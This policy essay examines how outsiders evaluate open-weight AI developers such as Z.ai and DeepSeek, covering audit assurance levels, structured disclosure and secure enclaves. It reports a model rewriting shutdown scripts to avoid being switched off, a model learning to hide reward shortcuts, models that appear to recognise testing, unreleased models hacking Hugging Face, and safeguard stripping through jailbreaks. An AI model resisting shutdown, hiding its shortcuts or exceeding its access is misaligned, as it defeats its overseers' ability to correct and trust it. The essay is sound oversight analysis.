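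Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three months before the framework appeared, so it could not have been following the framework at the time. Tse and colleagues nevertheless present the release as an example of good practice. They say Z.ai first gave the model to selected security partners for testing, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They cite Z.ai's announcement of 14 August, which came two weeks before the planned release of the weights, so it could describe Z.ai's plans but not confirm that Z.ai carried them out. Z.ai co-authored the framework and is in a position to know whether it did, but it is not an independent source.

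The framework does not include the evaluation results or the zone GLM-5.3 was in. Outside testers later removed nearly all the refusals of Z.ai's newest open-weight model for a few thousand dollars. If Z.ai had run the attacks recommended in the framework, it should have found that its safeguards were about as easy to remove. It may have concluded that the extra risk was acceptable, or that two weeks gave defenders enough time to prepare. Because a delay does not make the weights safer once they are public, Z.ai's reasons for the final decision are the most important missing information. Its next major release will be a better test of whether it follows its own advice.

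### Checking what developers publish

Outsiders with the weights can check many published results, and individual figures have generally proved accurate. CAISI reproduced several of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's scores. Z.ai's claim of a large improvement in GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits fits what Japan's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic found. Developers' selection of which results to publish is less reliable, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's weaker performance on CAISI's private benchmarks showed.

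DeepSeek's safety report is a useful case because some of its findings were unflattering. The company reported that 85.9% of unfiltered R1's answers under jailbreaks were unsafe, close to the 94% that CAISI found for a later version, R1-0528. The tests used different questions, jailbreaks and model versions, so the figures should not match exactly, but both imply that the model offered very little protection without a filter. DeepSeek's only obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness was to make its filter look more effective.

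For other models, outside evaluators have no developer results to compare with their own. Z.ai published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had already seen the weakness CAISI found on biology questions, had got a different result, or had never checked.

An accurate safety report can also miss a problem because nobody thought to test for it. According to ChinAI, researchers at Peking University found that the harmless-looking prompt "The distance between two paths in a tree" could make R1 reason endlessly, as could random garbled characters. An attacker could use such prompts to waste a company's computing power. DeepSeek's main safety tests graded whether answers were harmful, so they were not designed to find this flaw.

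Claims about the training process are the hardest to check. Outsiders cannot rerun Moonshot's in-house exploit test on the version of K3.1 Pro it kept, or inspect the run in which Google's model learned to hide its shortcuts. They could test Google's explanation by training two copies of a small open model, one with a penalty on its reasoning and one without. If only the penalised copy learned to hide its shortcuts, Google's account would be more convincing, but the experiment could not confirm the 36.4% figure.

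## Deciding how far the evidence reaches

An evaluator who has tested GLM-5.2 will probably never see Z.ai's training data or internal test results, and so has to decide which conclusions don't depend on them. One way is to imagine that Z.ai shares everything it kept private, and to ask whether any of it could overturn the conclusion. CAISI recorded GLM-5.2 making progress on browser exploits, and nothing in Z.ai's files could change that. But the claim that Z.ai has no stronger model would be false if the files contained one.

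### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for grading this kind of confidence. It defines an audit as an outside check on a developer's safety and security, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) set out how much access auditors need and how much they can conclude from it.

| Level | Access to the models | Access to the company | Confidence it permits | What auditors could still miss |
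|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | API access to several versions, with filters on and off | Written statements, interviews with a few key staff | No glaring problems, if the company's word is good | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Some access to internals; samples of training data and logs | Decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Company practice matches policy in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; long-running concealment |
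| AAL-3 (high) | Full access to all models and training data | Any record, process or employee, over several years | The conclusion is very likely true | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 (very high) | The same, plus tamper-evident records and checks on the chips | Unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

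Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best. They suggest AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, perhaps those within three months of the best. CAISI put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to six months behind, so Z.ai would need AAL-1. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. For example, AAL-3 might require proof of a model's training history, which Gensyn has demonstrated on a small model.

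CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was not an audit by their definition, because CAISI used only public information about the model. But a download gives an evaluator full access to a model's internals, which the scale otherwise reserves for AAL-3. The evaluator can train the model further to look for abilities that an AAL-1 audit would miss, and does not have to trust the company to supply the version it released. The evaluator has less information about the company, though, than an AAL-1 auditor, who gets written statements about training and can question some of the staff.

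A download can support high assurance about one model and less than limited assurance about its developer, so averaging the two into a single grade would be misleading. An evaluator may also leave much of the access unused. CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 relied mainly on prompts and a standard agent and did not test altered copies, so it was closer to the testing in an AAL-1 audit than in an AAL-3 audit.

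Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which auditors judge a whole company by one part of it. Auditors might examine a well-behaved flagship model and overlook a riskier internal one, or test one configuration of a service and assume that every user gets it. They might also see a model refuse harmful requests in a chat and assume it will refuse them as an agent. CAISI avoided that mistake with GLM-5.2 by testing it both in chat and as an agent.

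### Grading conclusions about GLM-5.2 and Z.ai

CAISI drew the conclusions below about exploits and refusals. Readers might be tempted to add the others. "Fails" means that the evidence cannot support the conclusion, not that the conclusion is false.

| Conclusion | Gap that matters most | Likely error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 can do part of the work of exploiting known browser flaws | None | Underestimates the ability | Stands |
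| GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious cyber requests | None of the four, but CAISI tested no altered copies | Underestimates misuse | Stands for prompts, fails for anyone who retrains the model |
| GLM-5.2 is safe to run as an agent | Training data and process | Underestimates the risk | Weakens |
| Users of Z.ai's app can get help writing exploits | Hosted service | Overestimates what users can do | Weakens |
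| Z.ai cannot build a model that writes exploits as well as Mythos Preview | Unreleased models | Underestimates Z.ai | Fails |
| Z.ai is careless about safety | Internal safety findings | Either direction | Fails |
| Z.ai poses little catastrophic risk | All four | Underestimates the risk | Fails |

CAISI's hijacking results are useful evidence for a company that wants to run GLM-5.2 as an agent. But CAISI does not report searching for backdoors, and even a search that found none would not rule them out. The claim about Z.ai's app is weak because filters can greatly change such results, as DeepSeek's did for R1.

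The claim about Z.ai's abilities lasted only until the company announced GLM-5.3, four weeks after NIST (2026) released the assessment. Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change, so a conclusion about Z.ai's abilities should lapse whenever the company announces a new model. A finding that GLM-5.2 can do something doesn't lapse in this way, because the released weights don't change, although better tools may later show that the model can do more.

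To call Z.ai careless, an evaluator would need to know what its staff tested and considered. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* handles a similar case well. DeepSeek released its V3.2 model without mentioning any safety tests in the accompanying documents. The article calls the release extremely irresponsible if DeepSeek skipped the tests, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot know whether it did.

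Some evidence about the industry makes it more likely that Z.ai did little testing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of an AI conference in Shanghai, reports that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. Several people told the Asia Society that American limits on computing power leave these laboratories with fewer resources for testing. That may be true, but Chinese companies want those limits lifted, which gives them a reason to make the argument. A general pattern also doesn't show how Z.ai tested one model.

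Auditors in other industries may assume the worst when a company refuses them access without a good reason. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same. But that rule applies only if the company has refused a request, and CAISI mentions no request. Its listed sources are its own evaluations and the results Z.ai had published.

The claim that Z.ai poses little catastrophic risk requires the most evidence. An evaluator would have to believe that the published weights are not very dangerous, that the hosted service is well protected, that no unreleased model is much more dangerous, and that the company can prevent serious accidents and theft. Suppose, for illustration, that the evaluator is 90% sure of each of these four claims and that the claims are independent. The chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If excellent tests of the weights raised confidence in the first claim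 to 99%, the overall figure would rise only to 72%, and certainty would bring it to 73%.

An alarming conclusion can need much less evidence than a reassuring one. If tests showed that an open-weight model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, an evaluator could call the developer a serious risk without knowing anything else about the developer.

### Whether the gaps matter for published models

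One view is that the gaps matter little when a company publishes its best models, because the weights are the main danger and anyone can test them. Hall cites the popularity of Chinese open-weight models as evidence that developer-controlled safeguards have limits.

DeepSeek uses part of this argument in a risk policy it published on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company argues that open release lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Before publishing any weights, it will test the model without its server's filters.

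Supporters of open release also compare it favourably with the secrecy of American companies. Forkast quotes the programmer George Hotz, who praised Z.ai's technical account of GLM-5.2 and contrasted it with the "nonsensical hype" of closed laboratories. Readers can learn little about a model's safety from an account of how engineers improved it, but Hotz has a point about closed models.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one that works across many kinds of request. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so evaluators don't know whether GPT-5.5's safeguards will hold. By contrast, they can test the exact weights that Z.ai released for GLM-5.2 as often as they like, and they know that its safeguards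 can be stripped out.

Foreign evaluators can have even less access. In June 2026, Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Mythos. Under that order, an evaluator in Beijing or Brussels could not have tested Mythos Preview as CAISI did for its July report. Because CAISI could test it, the Miami Herald slightly overstated the problem when it concluded that nobody could independently check Z.ai's comparison of its own system with Mythos.

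Outsiders sometimes learn more about closed companies than they can about Z.ai. The non-profit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have also assessed each other's systems. Such access is still rare, and as of December 2025 most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI has since promised earlier access but has not named a partner or set terms.

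Brundage and colleagues hold the opposing view that auditors should focus on the company as a whole. They argue that a model can cause harm without leaving the company, and that the risk also depends on the company's hardware, security and decisions. The accident in July, when unreleased OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, supports their argument.

Z.ai releases a new version about every nine weeks, so its models do not stay internal for long. This is a reasonable defense of weights-only testing as long as companies keep publishing their best models, but DeepSeek's new policy allows for exceptions. DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones on cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

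| Tier | How the model compares in an area of risk | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Standard procedures, including a test without filters |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but behind leading closed ones | Measures to reduce risk, further analysis and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | The same committee's approval and a documented safety margin |

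If DeepSeek follows this policy, it will be most likely to keep the models that most worry governments on its own servers. Evaluators testing its published weights would then get a less accurate picture of the company as its models became more dangerous.

The two sides are mostly right about different risks. Police worried about criminals using GLM-5.2 lose little by ignoring Z.ai's internal affairs, but a government worried about Z.ai losing control of a model in the company's laboratory learns very little from GLM-5.2. The view that the gaps matter little is weakest on hidden behaviour, because any backdoor is included in the published weights and the missing training records might help explain it.

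### What would narrow the gaps

The easiest remedy is structured disclosure, in which every developer answers the same questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) comes from one such questionnaire. The questions cover how much access outside testers had, from an ordinary API with filters to direct access to the weights, and how long they had it before release. The question about time is especially useful for open-weight models because developers cannot recall them.

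DeepSeek's policy will give outsiders slightly more information about its internal safety findings. In future model cards, the company will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. If a card also gives the model's tier, outsiders can check an L1 rating by testing the weights against the best open-weight alternative. They will not be able to check a claimed safety margin, because DeepSeek has not committed to publishing the full analysis behind it.

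The ethics committee that approves L2 and L3 releases is not independent either. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee has at least seven members from inside the company, including the product and operations teams, and invites outside experts when necessary. 刘 also questions whether AI companies will keep such self-imposed promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

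Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek assigns tiers to models before release. DeepSeek could therefore announce that it had an unreleased model in the L3 tier for cyberattacks without describing the model. Competitors would learn a little about its progress, but governments would no longer have to guess whether its published models were its strongest.

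Testing the same model with and without the developer's filters would narrow the gap in evidence about the hosted service. DeepSeek commissioned such a test in 2026. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested an August version of V4 Pro through an API, with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and V4 Pro's own predecessor. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests. It says that DeepSeek did not review or change the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome.

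V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and the guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points. These attacks were a harder test than the fixed set of jailbreaks that DeepSeek had used on R1. The shutdown figures are less reliable because Concordia AI often found signs that the model recognised it was being tested, so it might behave differently in real use.

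Concordia AI depends on the goodwill of the industry it evaluates. Brundage and colleagues point out that a fee agreed in advance does not remove the temptation to please a client who might offer more work. Concordia AI also wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was in the comparison. But Concordia AI published a figure that led to unfavorable headlines about the company paying it, which is some evidence of independence.

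Concordia AI still had only shallow access. It based its conclusions on API tests, so it covered much of the testing in an AAL-1 audit but not the examination of the company. The assessment also came late, on 25 November, more than three months after DeepSeek released the model on 13 August (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*). Even so, commissioning an assessment was an unusual step for a Chinese developer. 范 (2026), in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本*, reports that American companies had commissioned most such audits until then.

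Confidential access could narrow the gaps in training data and internal findings, but it has to protect secrets on both sides. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the difficulty using sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E be the information that the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M the information that the owner needs from the evaluator. The two have a mutual privacy problem if

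P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The evaluator and the developer each need something that the other wants to hide. For example, CAISI might need Z.ai's training data to check whether test questions had leaked into it, while Z.ai might want to see CAISI's private questions before accepting a poor result.

Releasing the weights solves this problem for tests of the model itself. Z.ai gives up what is usually a company's most valuable secret, and CAISI can run its private PortBench tasks without showing them to anyone. The problem returns when evaluators test the hosted service, where the developer can record their questions, or want to inspect the training data. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers may hide their data to protect themselves from copyright claims and privacy law as well as competitors.

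Z.ai and CAISI could use a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. Z.ai would load its training data, CAISI would load its questions, and a program that both had approved would report only the number of matches. Brundage and colleagues say that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried secure enclaves, but only with small systems not in production. CAISI would also need a way to confirm that Z.ai had loaded the real data. For documents and interviews, simpler arrangements might be enough, such as letting a few auditors read the files at the company's offices under a nondisclosure agreement.

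Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to an audit. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, or 0.3% to 0.6% of the $105 million in 2025 revenue that CAISI reports for Z.ai. They put an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 at several million dollars a year. Z.ai would probably worry more about what an auditor might find. American agencies accuse the company of distilling American models, and opening its training records to CAISI could give the US government evidence for that accusation. Z.ai would find an independent auditor easier to accept. There is a precedent for this with an open-weight model, since outside reviewers have already examined OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss.

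Governments could do some joint testing without asking developers for anything. An American and a Chinese institute could run the same tests on the same published weights and compare results, much as CAISI and UK AISI worked together on Kimi K3. This would help them find errors in their methods and agree on what a model can do, but they would learn little about its developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that verifying an agreement between the United States and China on safety standards might require AAL-4, including inspections of chips and buildings.

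Researchers from both countries already cooperate on less sensitive work. The steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, though they all take part as individuals. Joint testing before release would be more ambitious. If institutes in both countries received the weights two weeks early, their findings could still affect the decision to publish, but the developer would have to trust two governments with a model that nobody else had.
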